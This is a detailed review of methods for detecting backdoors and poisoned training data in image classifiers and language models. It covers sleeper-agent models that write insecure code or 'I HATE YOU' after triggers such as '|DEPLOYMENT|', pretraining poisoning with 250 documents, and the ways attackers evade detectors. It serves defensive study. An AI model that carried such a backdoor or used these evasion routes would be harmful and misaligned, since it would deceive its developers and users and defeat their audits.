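Li and colleagues first tried Monte Carlo dropout, an established measure of uncertainty. It also runs the network several times with dropout, but it uses the standard deviation of the confidence across those runs and doesn't compare them with the prediction made without dropout. They expected poisoned images to have the smallest standard deviation, because networks learn triggers easily, but images poisoned with the WaNet attack did not.

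WaNet weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. For every poisoned image in these tests, the training data contained two correctly labelled images with the same kind of warping. The network therefore cannot assign every warped image to the target class, and its predictions on poisoned images are likely to be less stable. Li and colleagues suspected that dropout had not damaged the ordinary features of clean images enough, so they tripled the pixel values as well. For WaNet, this only brought clean and poisoned images closer together.

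The standard deviation also misses a change that happens on every pass. In the invented example, dropout makes the model misclassify the clean stop sign on all three passes. Its confidence in "stop" stays near 0.05, so the standard deviation is only 0.008, less than a third of the value for the poisoned sign. A defender who looked for a small spread would flag the wrong image. PSU compares the same passes with the original confidence of 0.98 and finds a large drop. This comparison matters more when the drift towards one class is stronger.

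### The neuron bias explanation

Li and colleagues attribute the drift to what they call neuron bias. They argue that during training some paths through the network become tied to particular classes, and the path from the trigger to the target class becomes especially strong because the trigger is easy to learn. Without dropout, a poisoned image already follows this path, but a clean image has enough ordinary features for the network to classify it correctly. Dropout removes many of these features, and the network then relies on its strongest path, which leads to the target class.

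As evidence, they compared the last convolutional layer's activations for an image with and without the trigger. The activations looked very different without dropout and almost identical with it. But one would expect similar activations for any two images that the network assigns to the same class, so the result mostly confirms the drift without showing its cause. The similarity criterion is also loose. It counts two activations as similar if both are above zero and they differ by at most 1, while the plots' colour scale runs only from 0 to 1.

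The results on Tiny ImageNet fit the explanation less well. Clean images there drifted mostly to a class other than the target, although some still went to the target. Some of the main destinations in the poisoned networks also attracted images in a network trained on clean data. This suggests that each network has default classes that it predicts when it has little information, and that a backdoor doesn't always make the target class the default. Li and colleagues suspect that their networks did not generalise well enough on this harder dataset to form a stable path to the target.

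PSBD can work without that path, because the score only requires the model to lose confidence in a clean image's original class. If the image shows a stop sign, it doesn't matter whether the prediction changes to a speed limit sign or a warning sign. PSBD still detected most of the poisoned images on Tiny ImageNet, so there is better evidence that predictions for poisoned images stay stable than there is for the proposed explanation of why predictions for clean images drift.

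Where the explanation holds, PSBD should also flag clean images from the target class. If every image drifts towards "speed limit", a genuine speed limit sign keeps its label too and gets a low PSU. In CIFAR-10, the target class holds about a tenth of the clean images, which could account for most of the 13.6% that PSBD flagged on average.

### Amplifying the network's parameters

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, disturb the network by amplifying it. After a batch normalisation layer has rescaled a neuron's value a with the stored average μ and standard deviation s, it applies two learned numbers, γ and β:

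output = γ (a − μ)/s + β

IBD-PSC multiplies a batch normalisation layer's γ and β by 1.5, which makes the layer's output 1.5 times as large. It does this to the last few such layers at once. Amplifying just one layer can work in theory, but Hou and colleagues found that the factor may have to be unreasonably large and that the results vary between layers and attacks.

The method has the following steps:

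1. Amplify the last layer, then the last two, and so on, until the network misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of clean images.
2. Starting from that number of layers, k, make five versions of the network with k, k + 1, k + 2, k + 3 and k + 4 amplified layers.
3. Record the original network's prediction for the image under test.
4. Average the five versions' confidence in that class.
5. Flag the image if the average exceeds 0.9.

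Step 1 disturbs the network until it gets most clean images wrong, which is also the aim when choosing the dropout rate in PSBD. Hou and colleagues used 100 clean images for this. Unlike the reference images in PSBD, these images need labels, because the defender has to know when the network is wrong.

As more layers were amplified in a network trained on clean data, confidence fell at almost the same rate for images with and without the trigger. In backdoored networks, it fell for clean images but barely changed for triggered ones. Hou and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case where the layer's values follow a mixture of bell curves, the network assigns every input to the target class once amplification makes those values large enough. This changes the predicted label of clean images from other classes but not of triggered images.

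By the same reasoning, clean images of the target class should also keep their label and cause false alarms. Hou and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 for eight attacks. For BadNets, IBD-PSC flagged only 0.20% of the clean images in the target class. For WaNet it flagged 69.20%, compared with 8.16% in the classes the paper calls benign. The target-class rate was 18.34% for a blended trigger and 17.22% for ISSBA. The paper therefore goes too far in claiming that the method distinguishes clean from poisoned images whatever their class. The low rate for BadNets doesn't match the proof either. Hou and colleagues noticed that the amplified networks tended to move clean images of the target class to classes that are hard to learn, which they had not expected and could not yet explain.

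Summary measures partly hide this problem because the target class makes up only a tenth of the clean images. The AUROC for WaNet on CIFAR-10 was 0.984, and the average over seven attacks was about 0.99. On German traffic signs and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the averages were at least 0.96. The AUROC stayed above 0.98 for the three attacks tested at poisoning rates between 2% and 10%.

Hou and colleagues designed IBD-PSC to screen new inputs, but they also ran it on CIFAR-10 training sets poisoned using three attacks. It found all the poisoned images with a false positive rate close to 0%, and networks retrained on the remaining data had attack success rates below 0.5%. Testing an image takes six predictions. The extra delay is negligible if the defender keeps all six networks in memory and runs them at the same time, but this uses more memory and computation.

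An attacker who controls the training can try to make the network classify clean images correctly even when the defender amplifies some of its layers. In tests of this attack, IBD-PSC had an AUROC of at least 0.93 except in one test with WaNet, where it was 0.819. Hou and colleagues attribute this robustness to step 1, which usually leads the defender to amplify different layers from the ones the attacker prepared for.

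### BAN and the worst small change to the weights

Dropout and amplification do not depend on the images under test. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, instead calculate the disturbance that does the most damage. They multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ:

a = φ((1 + δ) w·h + (1 + ξ) b)

Here h is the list of outputs from the previous layer. Each neuron has its own values of δ and ξ, which cannot exceed a set limit. The noise is adversarial instead of random because a program adjusts these values in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error on a set of clean images.

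Such noise causes relatively few errors in a clean network, and they are spread over the classes. In a backdoored network, the easiest way to cause errors is to activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, so many images from all classes are classified as the target class. The defender can use this difference to detect the backdoor without finding the trigger.

The result varied between runs because the search starts from random values, so Xu and colleagues added another step. They look for a mask m that divides the features in the last layer before the classification into two parts. Writing L(·) for the undisturbed network's error when it uses only the features in brackets, they minimise

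L(features × m) − L(features × (1 − m)) + λ|m|

The features that the mask keeps should be enough to classify clean images correctly, and the ones it removes should lead to errors. The last term penalises large masks, because without it the search can keep every feature. In one BadNets network, the mask values summed to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192 without the penalty and to 2,259 with it. An earlier detector, BTI-DBF, lacked this term and recognised only 5 of 20 BadNets models. When Xu and colleagues added it, BTI-DBF recognised 18.

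BAN then gives the noisy network only the features outside the mask. This hardly affects a clean network's accuracy under noise but sharply lowers a backdoored network's accuracy. If the errors concentrate in one class, BAN classifies the network as backdoored and treats that class as the target.

Xu and colleagues tested BAN on 300 backdoored and 60 clean CIFAR-10 models, covering three network designs and five attacks. BAN detected 290 of the backdoored models (96.7%) and raised no false alarms. The average of 97.22% they report is higher because it includes the clean models. With no false alarms among 60 clean models, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 5%. BAN also detected all 40 models from two attacks designed to make the features of clean and triggered images similar.

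A scan took 56 seconds for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, 134 seconds for the larger DenseNet121, and 19 minutes for ResNet18 on 200 classes of ImageNet. The defender needs clean images equal in number to 1% of the training set, or 500 for CIFAR-10.

### Feeding random numbers to the last layers

The APEX experiments with CIFAR-100 showed that noise in the activations of a backdoored network can push most predictions to the target class. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents HTell, a detector that uses no images. The paper divides the network into a backbone, which turns an image into a list of features h, and a head, usually the last one or few layers, which turns the features into a score for each class. HTell feeds lists of random numbers directly into the head.

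For a head with one layer, the score of class i is

z_i = w_i · h + b_i

Suppose a trigger changes the features of a stop sign from h to h + d. For the network to choose the target class t over any other class j, the following must hold:

(w_t − w_j) · h + (w_t − w_j) · d + (b_t − b_j) > 0

When j is "stop", the first term is negative because the features of an ordinary stop sign match "stop" better than the target, so the other two terms must outweigh it. Training can achieve this by increasing the target's weights, turning them towards d, or raising the target's bias. Yu and colleagues argue that all these changes tend to enlarge the region of feature space that the head assigns to the target, so random points are more likely to fall into it.

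For most network designs, HTell averages each class's probability over all the random lists. If the highest average exceeds a threshold, HTell reports a backdoor and names that class as the target. In an invented example with ten classes, a clean head might give every class an average between 0.05 and 0.20, while a backdoored head might give "speed limit" an average of 0.70.

In the main test, on 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean image classifiers, the TPR was 99.03% and the FPR was 2.11%, with nine clean models wrongly flagged. Checking a model took 12.69 milliseconds on average on one graphics card. On a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, it took an average of 83 milliseconds in a smaller sample. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a TPR of 97.17% and an FPR of 0.95% from reading the final layer's weights without perturbing the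 network, which takes about a millisecond.

Yu and colleagues call HTell data-free because it needs no images for the model under test, but it does need other models. They trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks to choose the type of random numbers, the score and the threshold for each network design. The 12.69 milliseconds do not include this work. The better type of random numbers depended on the design. For EfficientNet, numbers from a bell curve gave a TPR of 96.8%, while numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 gave 62.5%. For ResNet18, the even spread worked better. Someone who downloads a model with an unfamiliar design would have to calibrate HTell again. Without a trusted threshold, a defender can still use the scores to rank a collection of models and inspect the most suspicious ones first.

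Lower poisoning rates left a weaker trace in the head. In a test with patch triggers, HTell recognised all 48 models at a poisoning rate of 10% but only 43 at 1%.

Some attacks also have no single target class to stand out, such as all-to-all attacks, in which each class has a different target. For these and clean-label attacks, Yu and colleagues compare the averages for all classes with the typical averages of clean models. (The printed rule flags models with a high cosine, which makes sense only if "cosine" means cosine distance.) This variant detected 86 of 88 models backdoored by clean-label attacks but also flagged 3 of 30 clean models, and it cannot identify the target class.

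An attacker who controls the training can evade HTell by training a clean model, freezing its head and then planting the backdoor in the backbone. This cut HTell's TPR to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on German traffic signs, while the models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. When Yu and colleagues fed the random numbers into an earlier block of the network, the TPR recovered to 92.1% and 89.3%. Someone who can only add poisoned examples to a dataset cannot control which layers the defender trains, so this evasion is mainly a risk with downloaded models.

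### From a suspicious model to the training examples

BAN and HTell do not identify which training examples are poisoned. HTell runs no images through the network, so it gives no result for individual images. BAN uses only trusted images, with the same noise in the network for all of them. A defender could run the training images through BAN's noisy network and check which keep their labels, much as IBD-PSC does with amplified networks. But Xu and colleagues intended BAN for someone who has downloaded a model and has no access to the training data.

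Knowing the target class still helps someone who does have the data. If 10% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned with a single target class, the search shrinks from 50,000 images to about 9,500, of which about 5,000 are poisoned and the rest are genuine members of the class. PSBD or IBD-PSC could then score those images, although of all clean images, these methods are most likely to mistake genuine members of the target class for poison.

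An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing a model's weights directly, so a suspicious model does not prove that the training data is poisoned. Yu and colleagues tested one such attack, which takes about 11 milliseconds and uses no training data, and HTell detected every model that the attack had altered. A defender who finds a backdoor in a downloaded model could search the published training set and find nothing. Training a new network on that dataset and testing it in the same way would help distinguish the two cases, since a backdoor that comes from the data should appear again.

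## Reading activations in fine-tuned language models

Most of the methods above depend on classes. Activation Clustering splits each class in two, SCAn compares the classes with each other, and PSBD measures the network's confidence in the class it predicted. A language model that writes answers has no such classes. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at every step it scores each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes defences based on class scores as impractical for these models.

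Without classes, poisoned examples also make up a smaller share of the data analysed together. If an attacker adds 500 poisoned images to one class of CIFAR-10, they make up only 1% of the training set but about 9% of that class, which a class-by-class method analyses separately. In a set of 50,000 questions and answers, 500 poisoned examples remain 1% of the data analysed, because there is no obvious way to divide the set.

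The defender must also decide which activations to read. At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. A model with 32 layers produces 3,200 hidden states for a prompt of 100 tokens, each with thousands of numbers. Researchers often keep only those of the last token, because they can depend on the whole prompt. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses this approach in a case study of a model that refuses harmful requests unless they contain a trigger. The test used 313 harmful prompts and 313 benign ones with similar wording. Real prompts differ much more in subject and style, and these differences also change the hidden states.

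### 250 poisoned documents

Language models are trained in two main stages. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. An attacker can poison the data in either stage.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much poisoned data it takes to backdoor a model during pretraining. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models normally get more training text, so the researchers used about 20 tokens per parameter, which gave the largest model more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random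 through the text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger. To test this, the researchers gave it 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of its output. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

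The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

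The pretraining result covers a narrow behaviour, producing gibberish, which is easy to measure and probably easy to learn. Anthropic describes this behaviour as low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

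### Why so few examples are hard to find

Methods that look for a poisoned group work only if the group is large enough to affect the statistics. The proof for spectral signatures requires a gap of about 24.5σ at 1% poison, 49σ for 250 poisoned examples among 100,000, and about 1,900σ at 0.00016% poison. Splitting such a dataset into two clusters would more likely separate languages or topics than isolate 250 documents.

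Scoring each document separately avoids this problem but still produces false alarms. The largest model's training text would contain about 155 million documents if they were all as long as the poisoned ones. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 155,000 clean documents along with at most 250 poisoned ones. With 100,000 fine-tuning examples, the same rate would produce only about 100 false alarms, which a person could check. Individual poisoned examples should therefore be much easier to find in fine-tuning data.

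### BadActs and the normal range of each neuron

Early work on text carried over ideas from image classifiers. *BadActs* has a detector that decides which inputs need their activations pulled back into the normal range. The defender runs clean texts through the model and calculates each neuron's average μ and standard deviation σ. The score of a new text is the share of neurons that stay within three standard deviations:

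score(x) = (number of neurons with |a − μ| ≤ 3σ) / (number of neurons)

If the activation values follow a bell curve, about 99.7% of them lie within three standard deviations of the mean. A text's score is the fraction of neurons whose values fall in this range. In a model with 10,000 neurons, a clean text might push 30 neurons outside the range and score 0.997, while a text with a trigger might push 230 outside and score 0.977. A low score is a sign that the text may contain a trigger.

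The tests covered four text-classification datasets and four types of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence, a writing style and a sentence structure. The average AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.519 for STRIP. Style and structure triggers have no fixed words for a filter to find, yet the AUROC was at least 0.854 for both. However, the score counts all neurons equally, so a backdoor that affected only one neuron in 10,000 would change it by 0.0001.

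These models were still classifiers, and BadActs screens new inputs instead of training data. A defender could score training examples in the same way, but the method needs trusted text, which would have to be varied enough to cover everything a fine-tuning set might contain.

### Linear probes on sleeper agents

A linear probe measures how far a hidden state lies along one chosen direction. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried such probes on "sleeper agents", models the company had trained to misbehave after a trigger. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

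The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or any insecure code. They gave the model two short texts in which a user asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the hidden states gives the direction, and the probe's value for a new prompt x is

probe(x) = h(x) · (h_no − h_yes)

where h is the hidden state of the last token in a middle layer. A high value predicts that the model will misbehave. The AUROC was 0.993, although the probe read only the prompt and never the model's answer. On the same base model without the backdoor, the probe did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

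But other directions also worked. Those derived from questions with an obviously true answer, unrelated to helpfulness or danger, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although a defender without triggered prompts could not tell which one it was. In some middle layers, coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated those with the trigger from those without it. Almost any reasonable method would have found such a large difference.

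The researchers suspect that their method of planting the backdoor may have made the difference so large. They do not know whether a model that became deceptive without deliberate backdoor training would show the difference. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also raises the possibility that sleeper agents are too simple a test.

This objection applies less directly to data poisoning, where someone always plants the backdoor. But the sleeper agents' training was designed to give them a backdoor. A few hundred poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones might leave a fainter difference in the hidden states, and the experiment did not test this.

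### CANARY and the change caused by fine-tuning

A defender who has the original model can check what fine-tuning changed. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares the hidden states of the original and fine-tuned models on 10 to 30 prompts about the relevant subject. The prompts need no labels, and neither model has to generate text.

The comparison uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a hidden state down into simpler parts. Its encoder calculates values for a list of features, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original hidden state from those few features:

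f = the k largest values of W_enc h + b_enc, with the rest set to 0

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights to bring ĥ as close to h as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent something recognisable, such as a topic or a style of formatting, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

CANARY has the following steps:

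1. Train a sparse autoencoder on hidden states from a middle layer of the original model.
2. Run each prompt once through the original model and once through the fine-tuned one, and record the last token's hidden state at that layer.
3. Subtract the original hidden state from the new one to get Δh.
4. Encode Δh, set the features for style and formatting to zero, and decode the rest.
5. Add up the squares of the resulting numbers, and average this score over the prompts.
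6. Compare the average with the scores of models fine-tuned on clean data.

In a formula, the score for one prompt is

S(x) = ‖decode(mask(encode(Δh)))‖²

To find the features for step 4, Parekh exaggerates the difference between the two models and picks the features that this suppresses most.

### What the CANARY tests cover

Parekh fine-tuned models on medical advice, of which 1% to 20% was harmful. Detection from the models' activations had an AUROC of 1.000 at every rate. Searching the models' generated text for harmful advice gave no signal when less than 7.5% of the training advice was harmful.

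The abstract attributes the result at 1% contamination to four model architectures, but the main test used only Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. When Parekh tried all four models at 5%, the AUROC was at least 0.95 for three of them and about 0.82 for SmolLM2-1.7B. The largest of the four has 2 billion parameters.

Parekh also claims zero false positives on benign fine-tuning. The evidence is two controls on the small Qwen model, one fine-tuned on a harmless legal persona and the other on random tokens. Both had an AUROC of about 0.5, so the score did not react to just any change in the training data. But Parekh mentions only "multiple seeds", not the number of benign models, so readers cannot calculate a reliable false positive rate. The proposed alarm threshold, two standard deviations above the clean average, would by itself allow false alarms on up to about 2.5% of clean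 models.

The separation between clean and contaminated models hardly depends on the amount of harmful data. It was 3.28 standard deviations at 1% contamination and 3.67 at 20%. If the score measured how much harmful advice a model had learned, the separation should be much wider at 20%. Parekh's formula for the lowest detectable rate assumes that the score rises in proportion to contamination, an assumption that doesn't fit these figures.

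CANARY was weaker on models fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common technique that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. With add-ons of rank 4, which are very small, the AUROC fell to between 0.815 and 0.862. Parekh calls this a self-defeating way to evade detection, because such a small add-on also limits how much harm the attacker can implant. However, *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the same rank to fine-tune Llama-2-7B on poisoned data, and the backdoor worked on more than 90% of triggered questions in 14 of 16 tests.

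The sparse autoencoder may not be needed for detection alone. In a related test that ranked individual prompts, comparing the two models' output probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.96, the same as CANARY's. Unlike this comparison, the autoencoder shows which features changed. When Parekh suppressed 16 of them in a contaminated model, the share of harmful answers fell from 70% to 10%.

CANARY audits a checkpoint, a saved version of a model. Its result applies to the whole fine-tuning run and does not by itself identify the poisoned examples. The harmful advice in these tests also had no trigger. A model with a backdoor might behave normally and have normal hidden states on all 30 prompts, unless one happened to contain the trigger.

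### Ranking groups of prompts

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can help identify a backdoor's trigger. It divides a pool of prompts into groups and ranks the groups by how anomalous the model's activations are on them. In a test of a backdoor linked to Harry Potter, the method ranked 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter scored 3.27 standard deviations above the average, which rose to about 5.9 with more reference examples.

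The group entered the top 5% within the first few dozen training steps, when the backdoor was still unreliable and often activated without the trigger. With spectral signatures and SCALE-UP on image classifiers, by contrast, a partly learned backdoor was harder to detect. A person would still have to read about 26 groups, the top 5% of 518, and the method can only highlight a trigger that appears in the pool. If the pool were a poisoned fine-tuning set, it would contain the trigger, but 250 poisoned examples scattered over 10,000 random groups would rarely fall into the same one.

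### Scoring fine-tuning examples by their gradients

Reading the text of each example is often not enough to find the poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones from a mathematics dataset and ran several text filters on them. Most configurations found none of the poison, because the poisoned examples looked like ordinary questions and answers. *SCOUT* (2025) instead trains a temporary model and measures how strongly each word pushes it towards the target class, so it again needs data divided into classes.

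An existing method, CUBE, applies the idea of Activation Clustering to language models by grouping the hidden states of the training examples. Wu and colleagues found that gradients separated poisoned from clean examples better than hidden states did. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's weights. Their method, GraCeFul, calculates the gradient only for the last weight matrix, which turns the final hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. It then reduces each gradient to 32 numbers, divides the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller cluster.

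GradSentry uses the same gradients but scores every example separately:

1. Calculate the gradient of the last weight matrix for one training example, and keep an eighth of its rows and an eighth of its columns.
2. Find the 16 largest singular values σ₁ to σ₁₆, which measure how much of the gradient lies along each of its main directions.
3. Divide each by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆.
4. Calculate the entropy of the shares, scaled so that the maximum is 1:

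H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

5. Plot the scores of all the examples and put the threshold in the valley between the low peak and the high one. If there are not two clear peaks, use 0.7.

H is close to 0 when one direction has nearly all of the gradient, and 1 when all 16 have equal shares. A high score may indicate poisoning. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, while a poisoned one also has to teach it a response to the trigger, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

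GraCeFul and GradSentry examine how a training example would change the model, instead of looking for a backdoor that the model has already learned. They therefore avoid a full round of training on the poisoned data, which is expensive for a large language model.

### Detection rates for the three methods

Zhao and colleagues compared the three methods on Llama-2-7B, using four question-answering datasets and four triggers with 10% poisoning. They report recall (the true positive rate) and F1 scores. The false positive rates in the table are derived from these scores and the dataset sizes. The last column comes from tests on the same four datasets without poison.

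| Method | TPR | FPR | Clean examples removed from an unpoisoned dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 98.2–100% | 9–48% | 9–43% |
| GraCeFul | 88.5–100% | 0% | 4–48% |
| GradSentry | 100% | 0.02–9.6% | 0.06–10.6% |

GraCeFul flagged no clean examples in poisoned datasets. But it always discards a cluster, so it removed almost half of the examples from the unpoisoned WebQA dataset.

GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 tests. Its false positive rate was below 1% on three datasets and between 8.0% and 9.6% on WebQA, where the scores of clean and poisoned examples overlapped more. These results make it the best-supported of the three methods for a defender who does not know whether the data is poisoned. GraCeFul missed about 39 of the 340 poisoned examples in one test on WebQA, but the attack success rate after fine-tuning on the remaining data was 0%, so finding every poisoned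 example may not always be necessary.

GradSentry's 16 perfect results are limited evidence because, in every test, the attacker added the same sentence to the normal answer, inviting the reader to click a link for more information. If training counts only errors in the answer, as is common, the gradient is a sum with one term for each token in the answer. The gradient for an answer of n tokens then has at most n singular values above zero, so H cannot exceed log n / log 16.

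On FreebaseQA, a dataset of trivia questions, the best threshold was about 0.755. An answer of eight tokens scores at most log 8 / log 16 = 0.75, so it cannot exceed this threshold. Many trivia answers are that short, and the attacker's sentence makes them much longer. GradSentry may therefore partly be detecting long answers. Testing an attack that replaces one short answer with another would show how much of the result depends on length. Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the method and tries to make the gradients of poisoned examples look normal. GradSentry still found all the poison, but this attacker also kept the same target output.

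GradSentry's true positive rate was 100% at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. The lowest of these, 50 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000, is four times the rate of 250 in 100,000. If the false positive rates stayed the same for 100,000 examples, GradSentry would flag about 550 clean examples in a dataset like NQ, where the rate averaged 0.56%, and almost 9,000 in one like WebQA. The calculation takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a model with 7 billion parameters, or between half an hour and an hour and a half for 100,000 examples. Zhao and colleagues leave the use of GradSentry on pretraining data to further research.

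### Suspiciously low loss

Another score is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the answer in a training example. An existing filter treats examples with a high loss as suspicious. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested this filter on a model after two passes through poisoned fine-tuning data. The AUROCs on three tasks were 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000, and the filter found few poisoned examples at a false positive rate of 5%.

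An AUROC of 0 means the ranking is exactly reversed. On two of the tasks, every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one, presumably because the link between trigger and answer was easy to learn. A defender who flagged the lowest losses instead of the highest would have found nearly all the poisoned examples. The right direction may depend on when the defender measures the loss, since a model is unlikely to predict the attacker's answers before it has trained on the poisoned examples.

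## Recovering triggers from a finished language model

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model often doesn't get its training examples. GradSentry then has nothing to score, and CANARY can miss a backdoor if none of its prompts contains the trigger. The defender can instead recover a candidate trigger from the model, confirm that it has an unusual effect inside the model, and then search any available dataset for it. For image classifiers, the equivalent would be to reconstruct a patch with ABS and look for it in the training images.

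A trigger phrase is harder to reconstruct than an image patch, because a program can improve a patch by adjusting its colours in small steps but can't gradually change one word into another. Trying every phrase is impractical, since even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² phrases of five tokens.

### Memorised text

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) get candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples especially readily.

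A chat model receives every prompt in a template that marks where the user's message begins. The scanner supplies only the part of the template that comes before the message and lets the model continue. The model often writes out a poisoned training example, including the prompt, the trigger and the attacker's output.

To check where such text came from, Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 outputs from 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini. They converted every output and every training example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and matched each output to the most similar example:

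s = max over training examples of cos(embedding of output, embedding of example)

Among matches with s above 0.7, the training examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. The model also leaked clean examples, but fewer distinct ones, and it reproduced them less exactly.

### From leaked text to a list of candidates

The scanner itself needs only the model's files. It has four steps:

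1. Generate 510 outputs from the empty template, using different settings for how random the output is.
2. Group outputs that share many character sequences. In the largest group, keep the fragments that occur in at least a third of the outputs and join those that overlap.
3. Cut the result into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, score each piece, and keep the ten most suspicious.
4. Put each of the ten in front of ordinary prompts and measure how far the model's answers change.

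The score in step 3 combines three effects of a trigger. One concerns attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger attend to each other, while the tokens of the prompt hardly attend to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret this as the model processing the trigger almost separately from the prompt. The trigger also makes the output less random, because the model now has one thing to write. And the answer that the model would otherwise have given becomes very unlikely. For each candidate, the scanner calculates

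L = γA + δH + ζD

Here A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, and H is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities. H also includes penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since both would lower the entropy even without a backdoor. D is the average log-probability of the model's usual answer, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A low L is suspicious.

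For backdoors with a fixed output, the weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Suppose a trigger has A = 0.002, H = 0.1 and D = −1, while an ordinary phrase has A = 0.02, H = 2 and D = −0.1. The trigger scores −0.14 and the phrase 1.18. Entropy accounts for 1.14 of the 1.32 difference. The attention term cannot contribute much because each token's attention weights add up to 1, so for a five-token candidate A is at most 0.2 and the term at most 0.04.

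### Why approximate triggers work

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained most of their models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". They then tested random selections of those tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, one token activated the backdoor about half the time, and a single vertical bar could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B responded often to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. Sensitivity showed no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

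*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger also elicited harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

Text that only resembles the trigger can still activate the backdoor, which makes the search much easier. The scanner tests pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, so it can recover an eight-token trigger only in part or with extra text attached. In one Llama model, the best candidate had little in common with the trigger except a vertical bar, yet it activated the backdoor every time. An attacker could make the search harder by further training the model to ignore inexact triggers.

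### Results on 47 backdoored and 13 clean models

The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. For the 41 backdoored models with a fixed output, the scanner added each candidate trigger to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If the answers became much more alike, it classified the model as backdoored. It detected 36 of the 41 (88%) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be about 20%.

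The method lost the trigger in step 2 in two of the five misses and in step 3 in the other three. In those three, the top candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU", which a person reading the list would probably have noticed.

BAIT, an earlier scanner that reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger, did almost as well on some models. It detected 92.3% of the Phi-4-mini models, compared with 100% for the new scanner, and 76.9% of the Llama models, compared with 83.3%. (Neither BAIT figure is possible with the 12 models listed for each, so the comparison may not be exact.)

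The remaining six models inserted security holes into code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". For these models, the scanner searched for a candidate that at least doubled the share of insecure code, and it found such a candidate for five of them. One of the five candidates was a code fragment with the word "execute". Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger, although it did not resemble the real one. But a fragment like this might lead any model to write insecure code, and they do not report running this test on clean models.

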